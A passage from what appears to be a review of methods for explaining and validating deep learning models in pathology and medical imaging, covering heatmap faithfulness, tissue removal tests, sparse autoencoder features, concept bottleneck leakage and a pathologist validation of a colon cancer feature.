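The researchers repeated this in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets (four of them on survival), two foundation models and three ways of pooling patches. On each slide, they ranked the methods and a random heatmap from 1 (best) to 7. The simplest method had the best mean rank, 1.8. It gives the model one patch at a time and uses the prediction as that patch's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the patches, averaged 2.1, and integrated gradients averaged 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention was often little better than random.

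The test probably favours methods that run the model on single patches, because the test itself runs the model on a reduced set of patches. Attention has no sign, so it is at a disadvantage when a good ranking has to separate evidence for a high score from evidence against it. The missing sign is also a real defect in a survival model, because an attention map doesn't show whether a highlighted region raises or lowers the predicted risk.

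Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues then checked whether more faithful heatmaps also match the biology. They trained models to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast tissue, then compared the heatmaps with measurements of where in the region the gene was active. For the gene FASN, the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, correlations on the four slides ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps had lower correlations for both genes. The comparison covers only four slides, but it is informative because the models were never given the detailed measurements.

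They also examined a model that detects human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancers with an AUROC of 0.90. They counted the cells of each type in the 10% of patches on each slide that most favoured an HPV-positive prediction, then grouped the HPV-positive slides by these counts. In one group, immune cells inside the tumour made up about 44% of the cells, which fits a known sign of HPV. In another, many of the cells were immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours are common there, so the model may have detected tonsil tissue instead of the infection.

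The researchers found this pattern by measuring what the highlighted patches contained and comparing the results with where the tumours came from. The heatmaps alone would not have revealed it. Heatmaps also don't show how a model combines evidence from different regions, as *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a model might treat immune cells as a good sign only if the slide also contains tumour.

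### Gradient explanations of survival models

Many survival networks predict a whole survival curve instead of a single risk score, and a property may affect early and late survival differently. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, therefore calculate a separate gradient for each time t:

sensitivity to input j at time t = ∂S(t)/∂xⱼ

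where S(t) is the predicted probability of surviving beyond t.

They tested the gradient method on 10,000 simulated patients. One variable was harmful before time 2 and protective afterwards, two had constant effects and one had no effect. For two of the three types of network, the gradients showed the first variable changing from harmful to protective. The third type assumes that each variable's effect on the hazard is constant over time, so it couldn't learn the change, and its gradients showed none. This is the right result for a method meant to explain the model, because the gradients reflected what each network had learned, even where that differed from the simulated effects.

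But the simulated inputs were a few named variables, so the test doesn't show that the method can identify a property in an image. Langbein and colleagues also applied it to a model that predicts survival in patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from tissue images, age, sex and two genetic markers. The model had a c-index of 0.713. For a 43-year-old man, the image as a whole lowered predicted survival, and the heatmap mostly highlighted cells that contributed to the lower prediction. The heatmap doesn't show whether the model responded to the cells' number, shape or staining. Langbein and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from these explanations.

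### Images that maximise a feature

Feature visualisation tries to show what a feature responds to by creating an image that activates it strongly. The usual method, activation maximisation, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the feature. Many different images can produce a high value, so researchers add a penalty for unnatural ones:

image = the x that maximises f(x) − λ × unnaturalness(x)

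where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, applied activation maximisation to networks that classify medical images. The visualisations became harder to interpret as the networks became more accurate, and Carloni concluded that simple activation maximisation does not give enough visual insight into such models. A network can evidently be accurate without having features that people can recognise.

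Even a clear visualisation can be incomplete, because a feature that responds to both mucus and lymphocytes might produce an image of only one of them. Strong activation by an artificial image also doesn't show that the feature affects predictions for real patients.

### Removing and inserting tissue

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents HIPPO, a method that directly tests whether a model uses a type of tissue. Researchers select the patches that contain the tissue, remove them from a slide or add them to another, and run the model again. The tissue is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if adding it to other slides produces the prediction.

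Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested models that detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, so the researchers knew which patches of each slide contained them. A model built on the foundation model UNI classified all 129 test slides correctly. After the researchers removed every tumour patch from the 49 positive slides, the model should have classified them all as negative, but it still classified 27% as positive. Among slides that had contained larger tumours, the figure was 41%.

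Removing a wider margin around each tumour, up to about a millimetre, reduced the 27% to 12%. The model therefore seems to have used tissue near the tumour, which a cancer can alter. It may also have learned an imprecise boundary between cancer and normal tissue. Its perfect accuracy on the original slides did not reveal this, or that it could miss a small tumour. When the researchers added a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, to each of 80 normal slides, the model missed it in 33.

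In another experiment, they added a blue square to every negative slide, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, and trained a new model. It reached perfect accuracy, and its attention map highlighted the tumours. But removing the tumours did not change its predictions, because it relied on whether the blue square was there. Anyone who checked this model by its attention map would have wrongly concluded that it detected cancer.

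Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also studied models that predict survival in breast cancer and melanoma. They removed the 1% of patches with the highest attention from the slides with the highest predicted risk. In 40% of the breast cancer slides and 45% of the melanoma slides, those patches had been lowering the predicted risk. HIPPO's search selects patches for their effect on the prediction, so it is not very surprising that the patches it found always raised the predicted risk.

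To test whether the models used tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which are associated with better survival, the researchers took patches containing these cells from low-risk slides and added them to high-risk ones. The average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing such patches from low-risk melanoma slides raised the predicted risk from 0.064 to 0.126, still far below that of the high-risk slides, so the low-risk predictions must also have depended on other features.

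These results support the claim that the models use lymphocytes, but each patch also contains everything else in that piece of tissue. Patches from low-risk patients might also have a different stain or tumour cells that are less abnormal. Adding patches without lymphocytes from the same low-risk slides would help separate these explanations.

Another of the team's experiments partly addresses the problem by copying each high-risk melanoma slide's own lymphocyte patches, which introduces no stain or tissue from another patient. Predicted risk fell by 10.8% with ten times as many of these patches and by 20.8% with 100 times as many. Adding patches from low-risk patients had lowered it by 59%. The two experiments involved different amounts of tissue, so the difference could be due to either the number of lymphocytes or something else in the low-risk patches. The melanoma model also had a c-index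 of only 0.557, so we can learn little about how well lymphocytes predict survival from evidence that the model uses them.

In attention models, removing patches also changes the weights of the remaining patches, because the weights must add up to 1. In the three-patch example, removing patch A changes the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and raises the slide's score from 0.5 to 1.25, even though A had contributed nothing to the score. Removing an equal number of random patches for comparison would show how large a change to expect from removal alone. HIPPO also cannot separate two properties that occur in the same patch, such as the number of lymphocytes and the shape of the tumour cells beside them.

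### Generated counterfactual images

Image generators can, in principle, alter one property inside a patch and leave the rest alone. HistoXGAN and MoPaDi are two such tools for tissue slides. In a typical procedure, a network turns a patch into a list of features, the software changes the features to raise the model's prediction, and a generator turns the new features back into an image. A pathologist then compares the two images and describes what changed.

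According to *SCALE*, most generative methods for slides edit small individual tiles. *SCALE* extends this approach to larger areas and whole slides. It tested nine kinds of change across six types of cancer, including changes from normal tissue to tumour and between growth patterns of prostate cancer. The edits consistently moved the model's prediction towards the intended result.

When a generator edits an image to change the model's prediction, success is only a minimum requirement, since the procedure is designed to achieve it. It doesn't show which of the visible changes was responsible. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 for each standard deviation of lymphocytes and doesn't depend on mucus at all. If the generator has learned from real tumours in which the two have a correlation of 0.8, an edit that adds one standard deviation of lymphocytes may also add 0.8 standard deviations of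 mucus. The score would rise by 2, and a pathologist who saw both changes could reasonably conclude that the model uses mucus. An edit that changed mucus alone would correct this, but the generator may have been trained on few such tumours and might render them poorly.

The model may also respond to small errors in an edited image that a person wouldn't notice, much as it might respond to an unfamiliar stain. Removing whole patches avoids this because every remaining patch is real, although together they may not resemble any real tumour. A convincing study would measure several properties before and after each edit, including those that were supposed to stay the same.

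### Removing what should not matter

Researchers can also test a model on parts of the image that should be irrelevant. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) recommends two negative controls for slide models. The first is to train a model only on tissue-free background. The second is to train and test a model without the regions needed for the task, for example by giving a cancer detector only patches without cancer. If either model performs well, something other than the intended property must be predicting the label.

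If a model trained only on the slide background predicts outcome well, that is strong evidence of an artefact, because empty glass contains no biology. Good predictions from patches without cancer are harder to interpret, because a nearby tumour can alter normal tissue. Both controls train a new model, so they show only that predictive information is available outside the tumour. To find out whether the original model uses that information, researchers have to remove it from that model's input.

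*Virtual-Eyes* (Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior, 2025) did this with chest CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial. Its program rejects unsuitable scans and keeps only the continuous block of slices showing the lungs, which removes the neck and abdomen. The study compared four models before and after this clean-up on 153 test patients, 36 of whom had cancer.

| Model | AUROC, original scans | AUROC, after clean-up |
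|---|---|---|
| Sybil, built to predict lung cancer risk | 0.886 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-18, a standard image network | 0.571 | 0.596 |
| RAD-DINO, a foundation model for radiology | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Merlin, a foundation model trained mainly on abdominal CT | 0.507 | 0.567 |

After the clean-up, the share of cancers that Sybil detected fell from 72% (26 patients) to 56% (20 patients). Hoq and colleagues suggest that Sybil and ResNet-18 had partly relied on shortcuts outside the lungs, such as the scanner table. They describe ResNet-18's performance as getting worse, but the AUROC they report for it rose slightly, which counts against this explanation. The clean-up also removed whole slices, so the table would still be visible in the slices that remained.

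The explanation is more plausible for Sybil, but the researchers trained it on complete scans and did not retrain it on the shortened ones. Its accuracy could have fallen because it lost useful information from the neck and abdomen, or because the shortened scans differed from its training scans. A clearer test would replace each patient's neck and abdominal slices with those of another patient of similar size. The scans would keep their usual format, so any remaining fall in accuracy would be better evidence that Sybil had been using information from outside the lungs.

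## Can features be separated or built so that each stands for one property?

A probe may need hundreds of features to predict one property, and removing a patch from a slide removes everything in it. Both problems would be smaller if each feature stood for a single property. Researchers have tried four ways to get such features, which differ in when researchers name a feature and in what the method ensures.

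| Strategy | How a feature gets its name | What the method ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | People usually name it after training | Only a few features are active in each patch |
| Concept bottleneck | Researchers choose it before training and label images for it | The feature agrees with the labels, as far as training succeeds |
| Disentangled model | People interpret it after training | Groups of features depend less on one another |
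| Counting cells and tissue | A definition fixes it in advance | The number follows from the definition, if the software finds the cells |

Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone do not determine the factors behind them. Each strategy therefore needs something besides images, such as an assumption about how properties occur, a second kind of data, labels or a definition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

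A sparse autoencoder takes the list of features z that a foundation model computes for a patch and rewrites it as a longer list h that consists mostly of zeros. In the version that Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used in *EXPOSE*, z has 768 numbers and h has 3,840. An encoder produces the sparse features, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original ones from them:

h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

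ẑ = W_d h + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, so a larger λ leaves more features at zero. Another common version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values in each list, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, an article on the uses of sparse autoencoders.

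The earlier network with mixed features shows why this can help. Its features were f₁, the sum of dead tissue and immune cells, and f₂, their difference. A patch with one unit of dead tissue and no immune cells has the features (1, 1). Each sparse feature corresponds to a direction in this space, assumed here to have length 1. If the directions are those of f₁ and f₂, reconstructing the patch takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single diagonal direction through (1, 1) needs only √2, or about 1.41. A patch with one unit of immune cells and no dead tissue, at (1, −1), also needs only √2 along its own diagonal. If most patches contain one or the other, the penalty favours a separate feature for each, which undoes the mixing.

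But suppose that most patches contain one unit of each property, which gives (2, 0). Two separate features would then need a total activation of 2.83, while a single feature for the combination needs only 2, so training now favours the combination. Sparse autoencoders therefore tend to separate properties that occur apart and merge those that occur together, which are the ones most likely to be proxies for each other.

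### Sparse features can also represent the scanner

Nothing in the loss refers to biology, so people have to find out what each sparse feature represents. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), one of the first attempts with tissue slides, reported that sparse features represented single, interpretable biological concepts. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, note that the 2024 study also linked some features to technical variation. A sparse feature can therefore have one clear meaning that is unrelated to the patient.

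Features that each stand for one property could be useful if researchers can find the unwanted ones and switch them off. Witte and colleagues cite *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) among the work showing that individual sparse features can be modified or suppressed after training. They tried to remove the scanner's influence in this way, using 8,141 small samples of prostate cancer, each digitised in two ways (ScanA and ScanB). They trained a classifier to distinguish ScanA from ScanB using the sparse features, set the features with the highest weights to zero, and used the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

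| Features used | AUROC, ScanA and ScanB | AUROC, four unseen image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original foundation-model features | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Sparse features, 256 removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| Sparse features, 3,500 removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that the sparse features partly separate scanner effects from biology. The separation can't be very clean, though, because results on the unseen datasets improved only after the researchers had removed 91% of the features.

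Even that benefit may have another explanation. The researchers first removed the features that most strongly indicated ScanB, so the 340 left were those that most strongly indicated ScanA. They had trained the relapse model on ScanA, and the unseen sets, with names such as ScanA.thin and ScanA.long, appear to be variations on it. Keeping the features typical of ScanA might help on those sets without making the model less dependent on the scanner.

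### Naming the features of a survival model for glioblastoma

*Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to interpret a survival model. The study used slides from 720 glioblastoma patients at three German hospitals and survival data from four cancer registries. Half of the patients died within about nine months of diagnosis.

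The researchers trained a model to distinguish the 271 patients who died within 180 days from the 262 who lived at least 360. The model gives every patch a score and adds the scores, weighted by attention, to get the prediction for the slide, so each patch's contribution is explicit. The model's AUROC was 0.67 (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). Among all the patients, those in the predicted high-risk group had a hazard 47% higher than the others, after adjustment for age, sex and a molecular marker called MGMT methylation. But accuracy varied by hospital, with an AUROC of 0.73 and 0.72 at two of them and 0.44 at the third, where the confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.55 includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

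To find out what the model responded to, Redlich and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 21 million patches from 1,878 slides in public collections. The autoencoder had 7,680 features, of which eight were active in each patch. They then took two samples of 100,000 patches from each hospital, one of patches that pushed predictions towards shorter survival and one of patches that pushed them towards longer survival, favouring patches with the strongest effect. They compared how active each feature was in the two samples and kept the 24 that differed most.

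Three neuropathologists looked at 35 example patches per hospital for each of these features, 2,520 in all. They agreed on nine possible categories, then labelled the features independently. They found that 21 of the 24 features each showed one kind of tissue and the other three each mixed a few similar kinds. All three neuropathologists gave the same label to 13 features, and they disagreed on another five only about how densely packed the tumour cells were. The model associated dead tissue and bleeding with shorter survival. It associated densely packed tumour, and brain tissue that only a few tumour cells had entered, with longer survival.

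The naming was fairly successful, but it is a limited test of what the features measure. The neuropathologists saw only patches where a feature was active, so they could not tell how much dead tissue the "dead tissue" features had missed. In the terms used for simulations, disentanglement was high because most features responded to one kind of tissue, but completeness was low because the 24 features shared only seven categories.

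The evidence linking these features to survival is weaker than the evidence linking them to the kinds of tissue they are named after. Redlich and colleagues selected the features by the model's scores for patches, not by how long patients lived. At the third hospital, the features mostly shifted predictions in the same direction as elsewhere, and the neuropathologists recognised the same kinds of tissue, but the survival predictions were no better than chance.

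The association between dense tumour and longer survival is also unexpected, since dense tumours are usually considered more aggressive. Redlich and colleagues suggest that such tumours might respond better to radiation or chemotherapy, or that surgery could explain the association. Patients tend to live longer when surgeons remove more of the tumour, and the extent of the operation may affect which tissue ends up on the slide. If so, a feature could measure cell density correctly but predict survival only because of what the surgeon did. The adjusted analysis did not include the extent of surgery, so it can't test this explanation. But the researchers could propose it because they knew what the features showed.

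### Naming features with pathologists' labels

Zafeiriou and colleagues used labels to name features during training. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, in patterns numbered 3 to 5. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsies, then continued training on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which are full of small holes. Each pairing of a feature with a structure had a learned switch that indicated whether the feature helped predict the outlines, and a penalty kept most switches off. After training, 69 features had names, covering six structures.

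Some of these names fit better than others. In samples held out from this training, all 16 features named after well-formed glands followed that structure more closely than any other. Of the 24 features named after cribriform glands, 20 also followed their named structure most closely, but only three of the 12 for solid groups of tumour cells and one of the five for dead tissue inside glands did. Solid groups and dead tissue often occur together with cords of tumour cells and share most of their features with them. The penalty on activation would be expected to cause this sharing, though the labels also overlapped.

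The researchers also tested whether the grading model uses the named features. They zeroed the features named for one pattern and measured how much less often the model found that pattern on 100 slides. For comparison, they zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with the same number of features as the named set and active as often.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in findings | Change with random sets |
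|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

This is strong evidence that the model depends on the named features. The random sets are a somewhat lenient comparison, because the researchers matched them for how often they were active but not for where. The named features accounted for 42% of all activation in tumour but only 12% in other tissue, and removing features that are mostly active in normal tissue should affect the grade less. About half of the pattern 4 findings remained after the named features were removed, so the model must have used unnamed features for them.

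The task was also favourable because Gleason patterns are defined by visible structures that pathologists can outline. Nobody can do this for the parts of a slide that determine how long a patient will live.

### Different training runs find different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values often learn different features. This suggests that sparse features are not the true components of a foundation model's features, which should reappear each time an autoencoder is trained. A researcher who reports that feature 4,112 predicts survival is therefore describing a feature of one particular autoencoder. Redlich and colleagues have released their autoencoder so that others can test the same features.

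The named categories seem to be more repeatable than the individual features. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming seven times, including three times with autoencoders they had trained from scratch. For five of the six structures, the AUROC for locating the structure with the combined features varied by less than 0.01. For the sixth, dead tissue inside glands, which had only five features, it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. Redlich and colleagues varied the size and sparsity of their autoencoder and found the same kinds of tissue each time.

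These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Two autoencoders can divide cribriform glands among different features, and in each autoencoder the sum of those features can still follow the glands. A ranking of foundation models by BioScore could be stable for a similar reason, because it depends on whether some group of features follows each cell type, not on which group does. This doesn't make an individual feature more trustworthy, but it suggests that researchers should attach a biological claim to a named group of features and then check it with a second autoencoder.

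Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. They cite an evaluation of 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers using sparse features did no better than those using a language model's original features. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the original features imperfectly, so they lose some information. If the same holds for tissue slides, a researcher who wants to measure lymphocytes should train an ordinary probe on labelled examples. Sparse features would be more useful for generating candidates to investigate, as in the glioblastoma study.

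### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers first choose a set of concepts and label images for them. One part of the model then predicts the concepts, and another predicts the outcome from the concept scores alone. Zafeiriou and colleagues describe one that predicts the structures pathologists use to explain a Gleason grade and then derives the grade from them. Because the prediction has to pass through named concepts, the names suggest what the model relies on.

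However, the scores can contain information beyond the concepts, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model has one concept, whether a tumour contains lymphocytes, and patients fall into four equal groups according to whether their tumours contain lymphocytes and whether they contain dead tissue. The cancer returns in every patient whose tumour contains dead tissue and in nobody else, so lymphocytes make no difference.

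| Lymphocytes | Dead tissue | Cancer returns | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| No | No | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |

Counting a score above 0.5 as "lymphocytes present" classifies every patient correctly. Lymphocytes are unrelated to the outcome, so a prediction based on the true yes-or-no answer would have an AUROC of 0.5. But if the model treats a lower score as a higher risk, it ranks three of the four pairs of groups correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75, because dead tissue lowers the score by 0.2. Anyone who looked at the model's weights would wrongly conclude that lymphocytes protect patients. A more flexible final layer could learn that scores of 0.7 and 0.1 indicate high risk, which would raise the AUROC to 1.

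Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because training can then adjust the concept score to reduce the error in predicting outcome. Training the concept part first prevents this adjustment, although a score can still vary with anything that makes lymphocytes harder to recognise. Passing on only a yes or a no would remove the leak in this example, but would also lose information about how many lymphocytes there are. Researchers can also check for leakage by replacing the scores with the pathologists' labels and seeing whether the predictions get worse. In this example, the AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

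*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the names of concepts can reveal little. The researchers collected 989 terms from the captions of educational pathology videos. Using a model that places images and text in the same feature space, they scored each patch by its similarity to terms such as "necrosis". They then trained slide classifiers on these concept scores for seven tasks with well-known visible signs, such as distinguishing two types of brain tumour.

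For each classifier, a language model turned the most influential concepts into a short description, and a second model compared it with a description that pathologists had checked. The agreement score, F1, is 1 if the description contains all the right signs and no wrong ones. With plain similarity scores, F1 averaged 0.11, not detectably better than the 0.09 for concepts chosen at random. Lazard and colleagues explain that similarity activates many related terms at once, so a classifier can base its decision on terms that don't apply. They didn't measure leakage, but it would look like this to someone reading the explanation.

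Requiring sparsity raised the agreement considerably, to 0.47. The researchers rewrote each patch's features as a sum of about 25 concepts, so each concept's score depended on how much of the patch the others explained. Doing this once for the pooled features of the whole slide gave an agreement of 0.50 and took milliseconds instead of a minute. But the sparse scores were less accurate than plain similarity for measuring an individual concept in representative patches. A method can therefore improve at describing how two groups of patients differ while measuring individual properties less accurately.

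### Disentangled survival models

Disentangled models try to separate features during training by penalising dependence between them. Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability*, developed a model of this type that predicts death from cancer using slides and gene activity. It summarises each slide by 16 recurring patterns of tissue, called prototypes, and the RNA by 50 known sets of genes, called pathways. It then forms one list of features specific to the slide, one specific to the RNA, and two lists for information that they share. Training minimises

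loss = survival loss + 7 × [D(slide-specific, RNA-specific) + D(specific, shared)]

The survival loss is that of a Cox model. D is the distance correlation, which is high if patients who are far apart in one list also tend to be far apart in the other, and zero only if the lists are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can also detect curved relationships.

The penalty reduced the average dependence across four types of cancer from 0.77 to 0.47. Dependence fell more for breast cancer (0.71 to 0.33) than for kidney cancer (0.80 to 0.62), which had the fewest samples. Some of the remaining dependence may be a sampling effect, because with few patients the usual estimate of distance correlation is above zero even for independent lists.

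The choice of penalty matters because features can evidently point in different directions and still vary together from patient to patient. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-driven fusion of pathology and spatial transcriptomics for interpretable survival prediction*, keep prototypes apart by penalising the squared cosine of the angle between them. Eijpe and colleagues' model scored about the same on separation by angle with and without its penalty on dependence, although the distance correlations were very different.

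Even if the penalty worked perfectly, it would separate only the lists from one another. Features within the same list could still overlap, and a hospital's influence on both the slide and the RNA could end up among the shared features. Eijpe and colleagues therefore used the breast cancer data to check what individual features meant. A pathologist described the prototypes, and the researchers calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a patient's predicted risk.

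Some of the results fit what is known about breast cancer. One important shared feature combined solid tumour with the activity of genes that respond to oestrogen. Two patients had similar-looking tumours, but the model predicted a much higher risk for the one whose tumour lacked the oestrogen receptor.

The most important shared feature, which combined a pathway related to the gene KRAS with tumour tissue, is harder to explain. The researchers found no clear relation between the predicted risk and either the pathway's activity or the tissue's appearance. They suggest that the model might use subtler information in the pathway's genes, perhaps about subtypes of breast cancer. This resembles leakage, since the feature is named after a pathway but can contain anything that can be inferred from the pathway's genes. The "tumour" prototypes have the same problem. They showed abnormal, high-grade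 cells in high-risk patients and more regular cells in low-risk patients, so these features probably contain information about grade.

The breast cancer model may also be a poor choice for interpretation. About 94% of the 928 samples were censored, which leaves about 59 with a recorded death from the disease. The model's c-index was 0.760, but its c-index corrected for heavy censoring was only 0.553, lower than the corrected 0.611 for a model using only age and sex.

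### Counting cells and tissue

The remaining strategy is to define the features first and then build software to measure them. Bannier (2026) did this in *HistoAtlas*, using slides from 6,745 TCGA patients with 21 types of cancer. One network divides each slide into tumour, supporting tissue (stroma) and other regions, and another finds and classifies individual cells, more than 4.4 billion in total. The software calculates 38 features from these regions and cells. One is the density of lymphocytes inside the tumour, which is the number of lymphocytes found there divided by the tumour's area.

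The meaning of such a feature is clear, but its accuracy depends on the software that measures it. The cell network was trained on only eight of the 21 cancer types. In prostate, liver and thyroid cancer it missed many cells, which inflated the measured share of dividing cells. If ten of 1,000 tumour cells are dividing and the software finds all ten but only 500 cells in total, it reports 2% instead of 1%. The tissue network hardly ever recognised dead tissue, so a feature defined as the amount of dead tissue would mostly fail to measure it.

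Bannier checked the features against gene activity, which is measured by a different method. In breast cancer, lymphocyte density inside the tumour had a rank correlation of 0.59 with CD8A, a gene active in the T cells that kill tumour cells. The share of dividing cells had a correlation of 0.56 with PLK1, a gene involved in cell division. These are convincing matches for whole-slide measurements, but most correlations were much weaker, with a median of 0.18 among the statistically significant ones.

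A feature with a fixed meaning can still be confounded when it is used to predict survival. Bannier tested each feature in each of the 21 cancer types and in all of them together, with and without adjustment for age, sex, stage and hospital. The number of lymphocytes near the tumour's edge, relative to the length of that edge, was associated with longer survival in breast and liver cancer, but neither association remained statistically significant after adjustment. Within single cancer types, differences between hospitals accounted for 3% to 29% of the variation in the features.

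Lymphocyte density inside the tumour was a more robust predictor. In all cancers together, each standard deviation increase was associated with a 13% lower hazard after adjustment (hazard ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.81 to 0.93). The hazard ratio for lymphocytes in the stroma was nearly the same, at 0.89, although Bannier emphasises that they were less protective. The difference is clearer in breast cancer, where the hazard ratio was 0.72 for lymphocytes inside the tumour and 0.93 for those in the stroma. The adjustment covers only a few variables, so in bowel cancer, for example, even an exact lymphocyte count could predict survival partly because it is a sign of MSI.

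### What these features cost in accuracy

Several of these studies compared their models with similar models without these restrictions. In the table, overlap is how closely the area the model marks as a pattern matches the area marked in the reference labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Study and task | Measure | Restricted model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafeiriou and colleagues, familiar hospital, average of four tissue classes | Overlap | 0.728 | 0.742 |
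| Zafeiriou and colleagues, new hospital, pattern 4 | Overlap | 0.658 | 0.623 |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues, new hospital, pattern 5 | Overlap | 0.507 | 0.439 |
| Lazard and colleagues, seven classification tasks | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Eijpe and colleagues, survival in four cancers | c-index | 0.708 | 0.700 |

Sparse features reduced performance only slightly in Gleason grading and improved it at a new hospital. The penalty on dependence did not detectably worsen survival prediction, since a difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between test groups. The slide classifiers that Lazard and colleagues built on sparse concept scores had the largest loss in the table. An ordinary classifier using the same image features did almost as well as the best one, so most of that loss probably comes from predicting through concept scores instead of directly from the image features.

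Redlich and colleagues also trained their glioblastoma model directly on the sparse features, and it performed substantially worse. They suggest that it overfit because it had 7,680 inputs per patch instead of 1,280. Bannier did not compare the 38 counted features with those of a foundation model. In the breast cancer study described earlier, a foundation model predicted immune activity only slightly better than 54 cell-counting features did.

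The small loss of accuracy in Gleason grading doesn't show how well the 69 named features would do by themselves, because the grading model received all 2,048 sparse features. Zafeiriou and colleagues deliberately kept the 1,979 unnamed ones so that the model would not lose evidence the labels did not cover. A model limited to the named features might do noticeably worse on pattern 4, where half of the findings remained without them.

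## What did follow-up studies of learned prognostic features find?

Even a feature with a clear name may fail to predict outcome in new patients, or predict it for a different reason than its name suggests. Researchers have pursued these questions furthest for a pattern of tumour and fat in colon cancer, a mammogram model of breast cancer risk, and brain age estimated from MRI.

### A pattern of tumour and fat in colon cancer

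In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a survival model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. All had stage II or III bowel cancer, which has not spread to distant organs. In tests, the model's AUROC for death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 for 1,239 patients from the same years and 0.69 for 738 patients treated later. Standard variables such as age, grade and depth of invasion explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores.

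The researchers sorted image patches into 200 clusters, using features from a second network trained to judge how similar two images look. They measured how much of each cluster a patient's slides contained, then used these amounts in a linear regression to predict the survival model's score. The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in the score in one test group and 80% in the other. Ten selected clusters explained 57% and 61%.

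The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called it the tumour adipose feature (TAF). The survival model gave its patches an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster. The model averages the patch features and then takes a weighted sum, so a patient's score is the average of the scores the patches would get individually. The patch scores are therefore good evidence that the model uses these patches. But each patch is about half a millimetre wide, and its score doesn't show whether the model responded to the tumour cells, the fat or the distance between them.

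The amount of TAF predicted death from the cancer almost as well as the whole model did (AUROC 0.66 versus 0.68). TAF may partly reflect how deep the tumour has grown, because most of the fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall. A tumour usually has to grow deep to reach it, and deep tumours are more dangerous. But depth is unlikely to explain the whole association, because TAF was still associated with survival among tumours in the same depth category (T3, which have grown through the muscle), although depth also varies within T3.

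The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the pattern in 200 patches. Two pathologists judged 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches correctly, and three people without pathology training judged 90.0% to 95.5% correctly.

### Pathologists score the pattern themselves

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether TAF still predicts survival when pathologists measure it. This test excludes some explanations that ordinary external validation does not. Stain colour is unlikely to influence a pathologist looking for tumour cells beside fat, and the scanner has no effect because pathologists can use a microscope.

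Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on archived cases. Then, without knowing the outcomes, they examined all the tumour slides from 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer at a hospital in Monza, Italy. They found no TAF in 138 patients, TAF in one place in 26, in several places in 31, and widespread TAF in 63.

The pathologists initially agreed on 72% of patients across the four categories, and on 90% when the question was only whether TAF was widespread. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers calculated

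κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

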